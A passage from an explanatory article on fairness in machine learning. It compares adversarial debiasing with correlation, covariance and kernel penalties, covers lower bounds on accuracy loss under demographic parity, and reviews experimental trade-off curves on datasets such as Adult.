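| | Women, before | Women, after | Men, before | Men, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False positive rate | 2.5% | 6.5% | 9.2% | 7.0% |
| False negative rate | 44.9% | 44.6% | 36.7% | 43.5% |

The largest change was that the model missed more of the men who earned over $50,000. This closed the gap in false negative rates, since the rate for women hardly changed.

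Zhang and colleagues call adversarial debiasing "hard to get right and often touchy". At first, their models often ended up closer to demographic parity than to equalized odds, and they had to increase the adversary's weight throughout training while shrinking the step size.

### Solving a linear adversary exactly

A correlation penalty is what remains when the adversary is linear and training can calculate its best move instead of learning it. Let v be the list of covariances between S and each coordinate of Z:

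v = (Cov(Z₁, S), Cov(Z₂, S), …).

Suppose the adversary outputs a weighted sum w·Z, and its score is the covariance of that sum with S. The covariance of a sum is the sum of the covariances, so the score is w·v. Doubling the weights would double the score, so the contest needs a limit on them. Let the length of w, written ‖w‖, be at most 1. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality,

Cov(w·Z, S) = w·v ≤ ‖v‖,

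and the two sides are equal when w points in the same direction as v. The best adversary's squared score is therefore

‖v‖² = Σ_j Cov(Z_j, S)²,

which is the covariance penalty. If Z has two coordinates with covariances 0.03 and 0.04, the best weights are 0.6 and 0.8, the best score is 0.05, and its square is 0.0025, the sum of 0.0009 and 0.0016.

The encoder also receives the same gradient either way. With the adversary's weights fixed at their best values, the gradient of its squared score with respect to person i's value of Z_j is

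2 · ‖v‖ · (v_j / ‖v‖) · (s_i − s̄) / n = 2 · v_j · (s_i − s̄) / n.

This is the gradient of the covariance penalty from the earlier training step.

The correlation penalty corresponds to an adversary that predicts S by least squares. Its guess is b + w·Z, and it minimises the average squared error. Write Σ for the covariance matrix of Z, and assume that no coordinate is an exact combination of the others. With the best b, the error is

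Var(S) − 2·w·v + wᵀΣw.

The best weights are w = Σ⁻¹v, and they leave an error of Var(S) − vᵀΣ⁻¹v. The share of the variance of S that the adversary explains is therefore

R² = vᵀΣ⁻¹v / Var(S).

This is zero exactly when every covariance in v is zero. *On the Global Optima of Kernelized Adversarial Representation Learning* (Sadeghi, Yu and Boddeti, 2019) proves a general form of this result for several attributes at once. It also shows that if the encoder and predictor are linear too, the full adversarial problem has an exact solution, even though it is not convex.

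If the coordinates of Z are uncorrelated with one another, Σ is diagonal and R² equals the correlation penalty. Otherwise the two can differ widely. Suppose the groups are the same size, Z₂ is noise with a variance of 4, and Z₁ is S plus that same noise. The correlation penalty is only 0.25 / 4.25, or about 0.06, because S accounts for little of the variance in Z₁, and Z₂ is unrelated to S. But Z₁ − Z₂ is S, so the linear adversary recovers the group perfectly and R² is 1. As in the earlier example of 100 small correlations, a small penalty is weak evidence that a linear adversary would fail.

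R² itself could be the penalty, but training would then have to invert Σ for every batch. Each batch would also need many more people than Z has coordinates. With too few people, the adversary can fit S perfectly by chance, so R² is 1 whatever the model has learned.

The link extends to equalized odds. Zhang and colleagues note that if a least-squares adversary predicts S from a weighted sum of the score and the true label, training removes any linear relationship between the score and S after controlling for the label. But because this adversary has a single weight for the score, a positive covariance among people with Y = 1 can cancel a negative one among people with Y = 0. The label-conditional penalty prevents this by squaring the two covariances separately. In their Adult experiment, Zhang and colleagues gave the adversary separate score weights for the two labels.

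Unlike adversarial debiasing, a correlation penalty does not require training a second network. The encoder also always trains against the best linear adversary for the current batch, instead of one that has not yet adjusted to the latest change in Z. However, the penalty guarantees only linear guardedness, so it can miss nonlinear information about S.

### Probes succeed where the adversary failed

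A neural adversary can in principle find such nonlinear traces, but if it fails to find them during training, they may still be there. Elazar and Goldberg (2018), in *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, trained networks on Twitter messages. The tasks included predicting whether a message was positive or negative, judged by its author's emojis, and whether it mentioned another user. The attributes to hide were the author's race, gender and age. The race labels came from an earlier model that used the author's location and words, so the wording of a message reveals them unusually well.

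The data were balanced so that a random guess would be right 50% of the time. In the sentiment task, the adversary's accuracy at predicting race fell to about 50% early on and stayed there, and was 49.0% after 50 passes through the data. A new network with the same architecture as the adversary was then trained on the same data, with the encoder frozen. It predicted race correctly 56.0% of the time, and 59.7% of the time on messages that the adversarial training had not used.

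| Task and attribute | Probe, no adversary | Probe, after adversarial training | Task accuracy, no adversary | Task accuracy, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment, race | 64.5% | 56.0% | 67.4% | 64.7% |
| Mention, race | 71.5% | 63.1% | 81.2% | 81.5% |
| Mention, gender | 60.1% | 58.5% | 77.5% | 75.6% |
| Mention, age | 59.4% | 57.3% | 74.7% | 72.5% |

Adversarial training removed more than half of the probe's advantage over chance in the first row but only about a sixth of it for gender.

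Elazar and Goldberg tried to strengthen the adversary by making it up to 27 times wider, raising λ as far as 5, and training several adversaries at once. In the sentiment task, neither a wider adversary nor a larger λ helped, and with λ at 5 the network stopped learning the task. Five adversaries lowered the probe's accuracy to 54.8%, but with ten the network could not learn the task. When they made race and sentiment correlate in the training data, every wider adversary left the probe more accurate than the original adversary did.

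Elazar and Goldberg also checked whether the encoder had memorised how to hide race in the training messages. New probes trained on 90% of those messages still predicted race better than chance on the other 10%, so it had not. The messages that the probes consistently got right contained rarer words. Elazar and Goldberg suggest that such words appear too seldom in training for the encoder to learn to neutralise them.

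The order of training may be another reason. The adversary trains against an encoder that changes at every step, while a probe can train for as long as needed on a frozen one. An adversary that has not finished learning has a loss at least as high as the best adversary's, so it understates how much Z reveals. A 2026 study of chest X-ray models, described in a later section, also found that adversaries failed to erase demographic information, so the problem is not limited to text.

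### Google's production classifier

*Putting Fairness Principles into Practice* (Beutel, Chen and colleagues, 2019) is the best-known direct comparison of the two methods. It uses a classifier from a working Google product that predicts whether an item breaks a product policy. If the classifier's score for an item is above a threshold, the system takes action against the item, which is bad for the user behind it. The model learned to predict the average score that several human raters gave each item in a sample.

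Few users had shared their demographic details, so the system could use group membership in training and testing but not when making decisions. This ruled out separate thresholds for each group. The team measured fairness as the false positive rate for a group divided by the rate for everyone else.

They found that this ratio depends heavily on which items one counts. The groups' items served different purposes, and one group had more items close to the policy threshold, where raters disagreed. They therefore proposed comparing items with the same average rating, so that the model does not appear biased against a group merely because that group has many borderline items. Without this adjustment, the original linear model had a ratio of 5.3 for the first group they studied, on a sample drawn in proportion to usage.

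In the comparison of methods, that model's ratio for Group 1 was 2.62. Replacing it with a network with one hidden layer lowered the ratio to 1.44. This was the largest improvement, and it involved no fairness method. Adding an adversary on the hidden layer lowered the ratio further to 1.04. Replacing the adversary with a penalty on the absolute correlation between the output and S gave 1.05. All results are averages over ten training runs.

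The two methods were equally good at closing the gap, but Beutel and colleagues preferred the penalty because the adversary was sometimes unstable and hard to train. They published ratios instead of absolute error rates, which were sensitive. They also gave no overall accuracy, so the study does not show which method reduced accuracy more.

The methods differed in more than the type of adversary, because the penalty acted on the output and the adversary acted on the representation. The team measured only decisions and did not probe the hidden layer. Lohaus, Kleindessner and colleagues later found that output penalties can make the group easier to predict from that layer, so equal ratios in this comparison do not show that both methods removed the same information.

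The results for Group 2 were weaker. Moving from the linear model to the network lowered Group 2's ratio from 1.76 to 1.25, but raised the false positive rate for both the group and everyone else. Penalising the correlation with Group 1 barely helped Group 2. With a separate penalty for each group, Group 2's false positive rate did not fall, but its ratio fell to 1.11 because the rate for everyone else rose.

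The formula for the correlation in the paper is misprinted. It adds up the deviations of the scores, adds up the deviations of S separately, and then multiplies the two totals. Deviations from a mean always add up to zero, so a programmer who copied it would get a penalty of zero for every model. The correct version multiplies the two deviations for each item before adding:

Corr = (1/n) · Σ_i (f(x_i) − μ_f)(s_i − μ_s) / (σ_f · σ_s),

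where f(x_i) is the score of item i, μ and σ are means and standard deviations, and the sum covers only the n items that do not break the policy, since the aim is equal false positive rates.

### An adversary that learns to correlate

Some methods keep a neural adversary but train it on correlation. Adeli, Zhao and colleagues built one called BR-Net, for attributes such as age, in *Representation Learning with Statistical Independence to Mitigate Bias*. An adversary that predicts age would normally minimise its squared error, but the encoder could then increase that error without limit by shifting every guess by the same amount, which removes no information about age. (The exact solution above avoids this problem because the adversary resets its constant b each time.) BR-Net's adversary instead maximises the squared correlation between its guess and S, and the encoder minimises it. A uniform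 shift doesn't change the correlation, and the squared correlation cannot exceed 1.

Their theorem describes what this achieves when the adversary can learn any function of Z. S has zero covariance with every function of Z exactly when the average of S is the same at every value of Z. To prove the harder direction, suppose the adversary outputs E[S | Z], the average of S among people with a given Z. Its covariance with S equals its own variance, which is zero only if the average is constant. If S is 0 or 1, the average is the probability of belonging to group 1, so a constant average means Z reveals nothing about the group. If S is age, Z could still reveal how spread out ages are, even with a constant average. In the terms of the previous section, this adversary estimates a version of the HGR correlation that transforms only Z.

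Adeli and colleagues tested BR-Net on brain scans of 122 people with HIV and 223 without. The people with HIV were older on average, and HIV speeds up brain ageing, so a network can score well by detecting age. The researchers trained the adversary only on people without HIV. The table shows balanced accuracy, which is the average of the accuracies for people with and without HIV, and the squared distance correlation between age and the network's features.

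| Method | Balanced accuracy | Dependence on age |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | 71.6% | 0.21 |
| Squared-error adversary | 64.8% | 0.22 |
| Correlation penalty on the output | 73.2% | 0.15 |
| BR-Net | 74.2% | 0.05 |

Removing age made the diagnosis more accurate here, probably because in such a small dataset the uncorrected network had relied on age instead of signs of HIV.

In a second test, networks predicted gender from 1,253 photographs of faces, with skin shade as S. With one standard network, BR-Net was 96.3% accurate and the correlation penalty 94.3%. With another, they were almost level, at 94.1% and 94.2%. BR-Net's features depended less on skin shade both times. But the correlation penalty again acted only on the output, so one would expect it to leave traces of S in the features, as these tests show. Adeli and colleagues did not test a correlation penalty on the features themselves.

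### Kernel adversaries

A nonlinear adversary can also have an exact solution. A kernel defines a family of nonlinear functions f and a norm for each. If S has two values and f has a norm of at most 1, the largest possible covariance between f(Z) and S is p(1 − p) times the MMD. The square of this covariance is HSIC with a linear kernel for S. MMD and HSIC therefore correspond to a kernel adversary in the same way that the covariance penalty corresponds to a linear one.

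Sadeghi, Wang and Boddeti (2021), in *Adversarial Representation Learning With Closed-Form Solvers*, did the same for least squares. Their method, OptNet-ARL, keeps a deep encoder but replaces both the predictor and the adversary with *kernel ridge regression*, which is least squares on a kernel's functions with an extra charge γ for large weights. For a batch of n people, let s be the list of their centred attribute values and K the centred table of kernel values between every two of them. The adversary's lowest possible loss is

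(1/n) · [sᵀs − sᵀK(K² + nγI)⁻¹Ks],

where I is the identity matrix. If γ were zero, a Gaussian kernel could reproduce every person's S exactly in any batch where all the Z values differ, and the loss would always be zero. The charge γ prevents this.

The encoder can then use ordinary gradient descent on a single formula. Sadeghi and colleagues report that training was stable and converged three to five times faster than alternating between networks. They also prove that if the encoder reaches its optimum, no model trained against an imperfect adversary can beat it on both accuracy and leakage, with both measured by the best kernel predictors. But inverting the matrix takes time proportional to n³ for each batch, and the guarantee covers only functions that the chosen kernel can fit.

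### Using both at once

*FairITR*, the 2026 method for recommending treatments, uses an adversary on the last hidden layer and a covariance penalty on the output. Chen and colleagues added the penalty as a safeguard because adversarial training is unstable. In tests on the email marketing campaign and a trial of stroke treatments, each part alone reduced the disparity in recommendations, and the two together reduced it most. The network with both parts lost less than 1% of the treatment benefit compared with the same network with neither.

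On the email data, the disparity fell steadily as the covariance weight rose. Raising the adversary's weight reduced the disparity only up to 0.05, and beyond that the recommendations generally became less fair. Chen and colleagues suggest that a large adversary weight makes training even less stable. A designer can therefore raise the covariance weight until the disparity is acceptable, but has to find the adversary's weight by trial and error.

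Their theory assumes an unrestricted adversary, in which case Z ends up with the same distribution in both groups. But the adversary in their experiments was a linear classifier, and training against it can at best equalize the group means of each hidden-layer coordinate. A covariance penalty on that layer would target those means directly, without a second network, though they did not test one.

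## Why does removing demographic information cost accuracy?

A covariance penalty, a kernel measure and an adversary all push a model to remove information about S from Z. If S is related to the true label Y, some of that information would also have helped the model predict Y. In Adult, occupation and weekly hours predict income but differ between men and women, so a penalty suppresses some of the information they carry.

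The loss in accuracy depends on how much the demographic information overlaps with the information needed to predict the label. Suppose the label is whether someone earns over $50,000. If every man did and no woman did, removing sex from the representation would remove the label completely. If men and women were equally likely to earn that much, a good enough model could remove sex without losing any accuracy.

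### A lower bound on the errors

Zhao and Gordon proved the minimum cost in accuracy under demographic parity. Let b₁ and b₀ be the two groups' base rates, r₁ and r₀ their selection rates, and Err₁ and Err₀ the classifier's error rates on them. The proof takes three steps.

1. If a classifier made no errors in a group, its selection rate would equal the base rate. Each error moves the selection rate by at most one person's share of the group, so |r₁ − b₁| ≤ Err₁ and |r₀ − b₀| ≤ Err₀.
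2. The distance from b₁ to b₀ is at most the distance travelled by way of r₁ and r₀: |b₁ − b₀| ≤ |b₁ − r₁| + |r₁ − r₀| + |r₀ − b₀|.
3. Substituting the first step into the second gives

Err₁ + Err₀ ≥ |b₁ − b₀| − |r₁ − r₀|.

Demographic parity requires the same rate of positive predictions for both groups, so the two groups' error rates must add up to at least the difference in their base rates. In the Adult dataset, the base rates are 31.0% for men and 11.3% for women, a difference of 19.7 percentage points. At least one sex must therefore have an error rate of 9.85% or more, however good the features or the model.

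The bound does not determine who bears the errors. Imagine a classifier that knows everyone's income and makes only the errors that equal selection rates force on it:

| Selection rate for both sexes | Errors among men | Errors among women | Errors overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11.3% | 19.7% | 0% | 13.3% |
| 20.0% | 11.0% | 8.7% | 10.2% |
| 31.0% | 0% | 19.7% | 6.4% |

All three rows meet the bound exactly. The classifier in the first row misclassifies 64% of the men who earn over $50,000, while the one in the last row wrongly labels about one woman in five as a high earner. Training for overall accuracy favours the last row because Adult contains fewer women than men.

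The bound also applies to representations. Madras and colleagues showed that no classifier built on Z can have a demographic parity gap above d, the score of the best possible adversary. The error rates of any such classifier for men and women therefore add up to at least 19.7 points minus d, and this minimum rises as Z hides sex better.

Real models make many more errors than the minimum. The unpenalised network that Zhao and Gordon trained on Adult had a parity gap of 18.9 points, so its error rates for men and women had to add up to at least 0.8 points, but they added up to 27.5. Most of those errors occur because a person's survey answers do not determine their income, and have nothing to do with fairness.

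### Equal error rates and equal means

The bound applies to demographic parity and has no counterpart for equalized odds, because a perfect predictor always satisfies equalized odds. But predictors are imperfect in practice, and *Improving Fair Training under Correlation Shifts* (Roh, Lee and colleagues, 2023) reports simulations in which a stronger correlation between Y and S also came with a worse trade-off between accuracy and equalized odds.

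Asking for both criteria at once brings back a hard limit. Suppose a model's demographic parity gap and both of its error-rate gaps are at most ε. Roh and colleagues proved that in each group

|b₁ − b₀| · |true positive rate − false positive rate| ≤ 2ε.

The second factor measures how well the model separates positives from negatives. With Adult's base rates and ε at 2 percentage points, it can be at most 0.04 / 0.197, or about 20 points. Zhang and colleagues trained an unpenalised logistic regression on Adult that reached 54 points among men.

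The bound also doesn't apply to a plain covariance penalty, which equalises only the groups' means. Suppose a score is −1 for every low earner in Adult, 2.23 for men who earn over $50,000 and 7.85 for women who do. A threshold at zero classifies everyone correctly. The average score is 0.310 × 2.23 − 0.690 among men and 0.113 × 7.85 − 0.887 among women, and both come to zero. The covariance with sex is therefore zero, but the classifier still selects 31.0% of men and 11.3% of women. No real features separate incomes this cleanly, and covariance penalties do lower accuracy in experiments, but the theorem doesn't imply that they must.

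### The extra cost of cleaning the data first

Zhao and Gordon's bound applies to any classifier that selects both groups at equal rates, whether or not it uses a cleaned representation. Cleaning can cause a further loss. McNamara, Ong and Williamson (2019), in *Costs and Benefits of Fair Representation Learning*, call this further loss the *cost of mistrust*, because the usual reason for cleaning data is that the owner does not trust the next user with S. It is the difference between the best combination of accuracy and fairness a user could reach with the original features and the best they could reach with Z. It is never negative, because a user with the original features could always compute Z from them.

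The cost arises because the best fair classifier makes use of the very information that cleaning removes. With the original features x, the best rule accepts a person if

P(Y = 1 | x) − c ≥ λ · (P(S = 1 | x) − c′),

where c and c′ are thresholds that depend on how the designer weighs the different errors. If group 1 is the favoured group, people who probably belong to it need a higher chance of a positive label. Take c = c′ = 0.5 and λ = 0.2, and consider two loan applicants:

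- Applicant A has a 55% chance of repaying and a 90% chance of being in group 1. Since 0.05 is less than 0.08, the rule rejects A.
- Applicant B has a 50% chance of repaying and a 10% chance of being in group 1. Since 0 is more than −0.08, the rule accepts B.

If A and B have the same Z in the cleaned data, the lender must treat them alike, which departs from the best rule for one of them. The cost of mistrust is zero when cleaning gives the same Z only to people who would have received the same decision without cleaning.

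A designer who knows the task can avoid the extra loss of accuracy. *On the Power of Randomization in Fair Classification and Representation* (2024) constructs a randomised representation on which every classifier satisfies demographic parity, and the best one is as accurate as the best fair classifier on the original data. The construction starts from the best fair classifier for one particular label, so it is little help to an owner who wants to release Z for unforeseen uses, which was the main argument for removing demographic information from the representation.

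### When the labels are biased

All of these results measure accuracy against the recorded label. Suppose that 40% of people in both groups would repay a loan, but the records of group 0 wrongly show a default for one in four of its good borrowers. Its recorded base rate is then 30%. A model that predicts true repayment perfectly satisfies demographic parity, but it is scored as wrong on 10% of group 0. That 10% is the minimum error that the bound requires, but here it comes entirely from incorrect records and is not a real loss of accuracy.

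*Don't Throw it Away!* (2022) tests this with synthetic data, where the true outcome is available. In its example, a decision-maker cares about a person's potential but can observe only their university grades. Compared with a model trained without regard to fairness, the fair model did worse on the biased outcome, did about equally well on the true one, and discriminated much less. It still fell short of the best possible fair policy, perhaps because of noise in the data.

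In real data the true outcome is usually missing, so a designer cannot run this comparison. Someone who believes the labels are biased has to support that claim with information from outside the dataset, such as how police record arrests. Without that support, the designer cannot tell whether a drop in measured accuracy is a real loss or a correction for label bias.

### When the link between label and group changes

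Removing S can also raise accuracy on new data if the model had been using S as a shortcut. This is probably why HIV diagnosis became more accurate when Adeli and colleagues removed age.

Roh and colleagues study what happens when the relationship between Y and S differs between the training data and the population that the model later serves. The covariance of Y and S is p(1 − p) times the difference in base rates, by the same identity that connects the covariance penalty to the gap in means. Dividing by the standard deviations gives

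corr(Y, S) = (b₁ − b₀) · sd(S) / sd(Y).

In the Adult dataset, the correlation between income and sex is about 0.21. If the group sizes and the overall share of positives stay the same, doubling the correlation doubles the difference in base rates, and therefore the minimum error under demographic parity. Roh and colleagues show that, under that condition, the correlation determines how good the trade-off between accuracy and demographic parity can be.

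Suppose a designer trains a model to select men and women at equal rates on the Adult dataset, then uses it in a population where both have a base rate of 25%. To equalise the rates in training, the model had to accept women on weaker evidence than men. In the new population it will select more women than men, so it has given up accuracy without equalising the rates there. In the simulation by Roh and colleagues, the classifiers that were best for strongly correlated data were also no longer best when the correlation was weaker.

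Their remedy changes the training data instead of the penalty. The designer collects the labels and group memberships of some people from the new population and estimates the new correlation. The designer then resamples the training data, changing the proportions of the four combinations of Y and S until the correlation matches, and applies any fair training method to the result. On synthetic and real data, this improved both the accuracy and the fairness of three existing methods, including adversarial debiasing, even when the estimated correlation was somewhat wrong. The method requires some true labels from the new population, which can take years to arrive in lending or criminal justice.

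### The best attainable trade-off

The bound is a minimum that real features may never allow a model to reach. A designer would rather know the whole trade-off curve for their own data, meaning the best accuracy available at each level of unfairness. Sadeghi, Dehdashtian and Boddeti (2022), in *On Characterizing the Trade-off in Invariant Representation Learning*, derived a near-optimal curve by choosing the encoder that maximises

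(1 − λ) · Dep(Z, Y) − λ · Dep(Z, S),

with λ running from 0 to just under 1. The measure of dependence is a sum of squared covariances,

Dep(Z, S) = Σ_j Σ_β Cov(Z_j, β(S))²,

where β runs over a set of functions that together can build any function of S, such as age squared. When S has only two values, this is the covariance penalty up to a constant factor.

The coordinates of Z must also be uncorrelated and have a variance of about one. This requirement loses no information, because a later layer can undo it, and it stops the encoder from lowering the penalty by shrinking Z. The best encoder in the chosen kernel family can then be computed exactly, much as in principal component analysis. The solution also determines how many coordinates Z should have, and that number falls as λ rises. In an experiment with artificial data, keeping all 15 coordinates at every λ made complete invariance unreachable.

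Because the measure transforms S but not Z, it detects every kind of dependence only if Z is approximately normally distributed. Otherwise, it detects only whether the average of Z changes with S.

The researchers compared their curve with existing methods on predicting employment from census data for Washington and New York while hiding age, and on predicting high cheekbones on CelebA while hiding the combination of gender and age. Adversarial training and an HSIC penalty, both trained by gradient descent, fell below the curve. A simpler method that measures only linear dependence matched theirs on CelebA, where the hidden attribute has four categories. This suggests that when the hidden attribute is categorical, much of the shortfall of existing methods comes from how they are trained and little from using covariance. Deleting age from the inputs made the attainable curve slightly worse.

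Dehdashtian, Sadeghi and Boddeti (2024), in *Utility-Fairness Trade-Offs and How to Find Them*, extended the method to raw images and to equalized odds, and estimated two curves:

- The *data-space* curve is the best that any model can do when it learns from the given data.
- The *label-space* curve is the best that would be possible if the inputs revealed Y and S completely. It depends only on how Y and S are related, as the lower bound does.

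The gap between the two curves is the accuracy that better data could add. For equal opportunity and equalized odds on CelebA and census data, the label-space curve was almost flat at 100% accuracy, as expected, since a perfect predictor satisfies both criteria. The data-space curve was about 20 points below it where models were allowed to be unfair and about 40 points below it where they had to be fair. So for these criteria, nearly all of the accuracy loss came from information missing from the data.

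On a third dataset, FairFace, the task was to predict sex from a photograph, with seven racial groups as S. Here there was no trade-off at all:

| Method | Accuracy | Equal opportunity gap (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 93.4% | 1.34 |
| HSIC penalty | 91.0% | 1.33 |
| OptNet-ARL | 92.9% | 1.70 |
| Estimated best for the data | 96.2% | 0.26 |

The estimated best model was both more accurate and fairer than the other three. Dehdashtian and colleagues then tested more than 1,000 publicly available image models trained without any fairness method. On CelebA, the most accurate ones reached the data-space curve only in its unfair region, with equal opportunity gaps above 11 points. On FairFace, a few beat the data-space curve, which is possible because they had been trained on other photo collections.

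The estimated curves may be too low, because the method isn't guaranteed to find the best model. But Dehdashtian and colleagues also estimated them on each entire dataset without holding out test data, which can make a model look better than it would be on new people.

Newer models may lose less accuracy when demographic information is removed. Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti (2026), in *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure*, gradually edited already learned representations to keep nonlinear probes from recovering an attribute, and measured how much useful information remained as they did so. More capable models kept more of it, because their representations separate different attributes more cleanly. Losses measured on the small networks of the 2010s may therefore overstate how much accuracy erasure loses today.

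### Limited data

An attainable curve describes what a designer could do with unlimited data. Fallah, Jordan and Ulichney (2025), in *The Statistical Fairness-Accuracy Frontier*, work out how close a designer can get to that curve with a finite sample. They study two groups whose best linear models differ but who must share one model, as US lending law is commonly read to require. Fairness here means equal prediction error, so the results do not carry over directly to demographic parity. Each point on the curve corresponds to one choice of how much weight to give each group's error.

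With limited data, the designer misses the chosen balance between the two groups' errors, usually by more for one group than the other. Estimation can raise one group's error while lowering the other's, even when the weighted total barely changes. The bound on the miss shrinks with the square root of the group sample sizes, so halving the bound takes about four times as many people from each group.

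Fallah and colleagues also derive how to divide sampling between the groups. If the designer already knows how the features are distributed in each group, as a lender with records of all its applicants might, the designer should collect more outcomes from the group that matters more to them and has more variable features. If the designer doesn't know this, and the features predict the outcome very differently in the two groups, they should sample similar numbers from both, even if one group matters more to them.

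### The first gains can be almost free

The accuracy lost also depends on where on the curve a model starts. *Fairness-Regularized Principal Component Analysis* (Xu, Yang and Wood, 2026) studies this for principal component analysis, which compresses data into a few directions and then reconstructs the original from them. The ordinary method picks the directions with the smallest average reconstruction error, which may suit one group much better than another. The paper defines a group's *regret* as the extra error it suffers compared with the best directions for that group alone, and adds λ times the largest regret to the average error. This penalty makes reconstruction quality more even across groups and does not hide S, but the mathematics is useful more widely.

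They proved that, under a condition on the data, a small penalty lowers the worst regret in proportion to λ but raises the average error only in proportion to λ². For example, take two groups of equal size with two features and one direction to choose. Group A varies only horizontally, with a variance of 4, and group B only along the 45° diagonal, with a variance of 1. Ordinary principal component analysis picks a direction 7° above the horizontal, and B has the larger regret, 0.379. Turning the direction further towards the diagonal has these effects:

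| Turn | Fall in B's regret | Rise in average error |
|---|---|---|
| 1° | 0.017 | 0.0006 |
| 2° | 0.034 | 0.0025 |

Doubling the turn doubles the gain and quadruples the cost, so the first small improvement costs almost nothing.

Where the condition fails, a small penalty changes nothing. Suppose B varies only vertically instead. The best direction is then exactly horizontal, and B's regret is 1, its maximum. Turning the direction by a small angle of t radians lowers B's regret by about t² and raises the average error by about 1.5t², so the penalty has no effect until λ exceeds 1.5. A designer who tries a few small values of λ and sees no change could wrongly conclude that the penalty doesn't work.

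Similar reasoning applies to a squared covariance penalty. An unpenalised model is at the minimum of its prediction loss, where the loss is flat, but the penalty still has a slope there if the covariance is not zero and the model can change it. For a smooth loss with a single, curved minimum, a small λ lowers the penalty by about λ·k and raises the prediction loss by about λ²·k/2, where k depends on the model and the data. Each unit of penalty removed therefore raises the loss by only about λ/2 while λ is small. Accuracy follows the loss only roughly, because it changes when someone's score crosses the threshold and not otherwise.

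## How much accuracy is lost in experiments?

On the Adult dataset, most penalties that nearly close the demographic parity gap between men and women reduce accuracy by 1.5 to 4 points. On newer census data, the loss is often below 1 point. One correlation penalty designed only to equalize false positive rates reduced accuracy on Adult by 20 points. These figures come from very different experiments, and some of the variation is due more to how researchers ran the comparison than to the penalty.

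### Making a trade-off curve

One training run gives one accuracy and one fairness gap. Researchers build a trade-off curve from many runs:

1. Split the data into a training set, a validation set and a test set.
2. Choose a series of penalty weights, starting at λ = 0 and usually growing by a constant factor.
3. Train the model several times at each weight, with a different random start or data split each time.
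4. Average the accuracy and the gap over the runs at each weight, and plot one point per weight.

On a plot of accuracy against the fairness gap, the *Pareto frontier* is the set of points for which no other point is both more accurate and fairer. One method is better than another if its frontier is higher at every gap. If the frontiers cross, the better method depends on how large a gap the designer will accept. The plot should also show the accuracy of always guessing the most common label, which is about 75% on the Adult dataset, because a penalised model below that line is useless however fair it is.

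Repeated runs matter more for measuring the fairness gap than for measuring accuracy. *FFB* (Han, Chi and colleagues, 2023) compared fairness methods that act during training, using 45,079 runs on tabular, image and text data. On tabular and image data, the fairness measures varied far more between runs than accuracy did. Over ten runs of an unpenalised network on Adult, accuracy was 85.4% with a standard deviation of 0.3 points, while the equalized odds gap was 14.2 points with a standard deviation of 3.1. A comparison with one run per method could easily identify the wrong method as best.

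### Where comparisons go wrong

Many papers report one point per method instead of a curve. In the Adult results of *Cauchy-Schwarz Fairness Regularizer*, one penalty reached 83.3% accuracy with a parity gap of 2.4 points, and another reached 81.8% with a gap of 0.7 points. Neither is better on both measures, and we can't tell from one result each whether the second would match the first at a lower λ.

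A weak baseline can make a fairness method seem to preserve accuracy, or even improve it. *Learning Fairer Representations with FairVIC* (Barker, Bethell and Kazakov, 2025) compares FairVIC with five other methods on the Adult dataset. The paper's unpenalised neural network was 84.4% accurate, while FairGBM, which adds fairness constraints to an ensemble of decision trees, was 87.3% accurate and had smaller fairness gaps. The constraints probably did not cause the higher accuracy, since tree ensembles tend to do well on tabular data like this. Comparing FairGBM with an unconstrained tree ensemble would better show how the constraints affect accuracy.

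Comparisons across papers are even less reliable. Han and colleagues found that the accuracies earlier papers report on the Adult dataset differ by up to 17 points, which is several times the accuracy loss from most penalties. They attribute this variation to differences in data preparation and splits.

Choosing λ on the test data can also make a method look better than it is. Suppose twenty settings are equally fair, and chance moves the measured gap of each with a standard deviation of 1 point. The setting that looks best will, on average, appear almost 2 points fairer than it is. In *Directly Optimizing Mean Demographic Parity for Nonlinear Regression*, Petrulionyte, Mairal and Arbel (2026) avoid this in their main benchmark by choosing every setting on validation data and looking at the test data only afterwards.

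Some datasets have almost no disparity to remove. On KDDCensus, a large census dataset, Han and colleagues measured a parity gap between racial groups of 1.4 points without a penalty, with a standard deviation of 1.2. Any method looks fair there with little loss of accuracy, and they advise against using the dataset to test fairness methods.

### Google's MinDiff experiments

A correlation penalty can lose far more accuracy than its fairness target requires. *Toward a better trade-off between performance and fairness with kernel-based distribution matching* (Prost, Qian and colleagues, 2019) reports an example on the Adult dataset. Prost and colleagues used a framework they named MinDiff, which adds a penalty to the loss equal to λ times a measure of the difference between two groups' scores. They tried maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) in place of the absolute correlation that Beutel and colleagues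 had used in a Google product. They applied both penalties only to people whose true label was negative, because they wanted equal false positive rates.

The network had one hidden layer of 64 units and trained on batches of 256 people. Each point on the curves was an average of twenty runs. Without a penalty, the network was 84.5% accurate, and its false positive rates for men and women differed by 0.12, although the plotted curve starts at about 0.14. As the penalty weight λ rose, the correlation penalty cut this gap to 0.02, but accuracy fell from 85% to 65%. Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) brought the gap below 0.01 with accuracy above 83%.

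Always answering "no" would be ten points more accurate than 0.65 and would have no gap. MMD reached a smaller gap with a loss of about 2 points, so roughly 18 of the 20 points lost came from the correlation penalty and its optimisation rather than from the fairness target. Requiring equal false positive rates does not force a loss of accuracy in the way that demographic parity does under Zhao and Gordon's bound.

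Prost and colleagues suggest that the correlation penalty matched only the mean and variance of the two groups' scores, not the whole distribution. That may explain why the gap stayed at 0.02, but not why the network was less accurate than a constant answer. One possible cause is the correlation's gradient, which grows as the spread of the scores shrinks, so a large λ can make training erratic. A few failed runs may also have lowered the average. For example, if sixteen of the twenty runs had always answered "no" and four had always answered "yes", the mean accuracy would be exactly 65%.

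At small values of λ, the two penalties did about equally well, so a designer who only wants to narrow the gap somewhat gains little from MMD, at least on these data.

Prost and colleagues also tried a range of kernel widths for MMD at three penalty weights and got the best results between 0.1 and 0.5, close to the standard deviation of the scores. Very small widths lowered accuracy sharply, probably because the kernel then reacts to any difference between the groups. A Gaussian kernel and a Laplace kernel, which falls off more slowly at long distances, gave similar results.

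They then used MMD in two Google systems. The first was a classifier like the one Beutel and colleagues had studied. The protected group's false positive rate was 5.22 times the majority's with the correlation penalty and 2.82 times with MMD.

The second system was a recommender, which ranks items by how likely the user is to click on them. Here they measured how often the model ranked the clicked item higher in random pairs where the user clicked exactly one. The gap was the difference in this accuracy between pairs whose clicked item belonged to the subgroup and pairs whose clicked item did not. A correlation penalty on such pairs cut the total gap by 60%, and MMD cut the rest by 65%, leaving about 14% of the original. Prost and colleagues describe the effect on the main task as neutral in both systems, but give no accuracy figures.

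### Adult compared with newer census data

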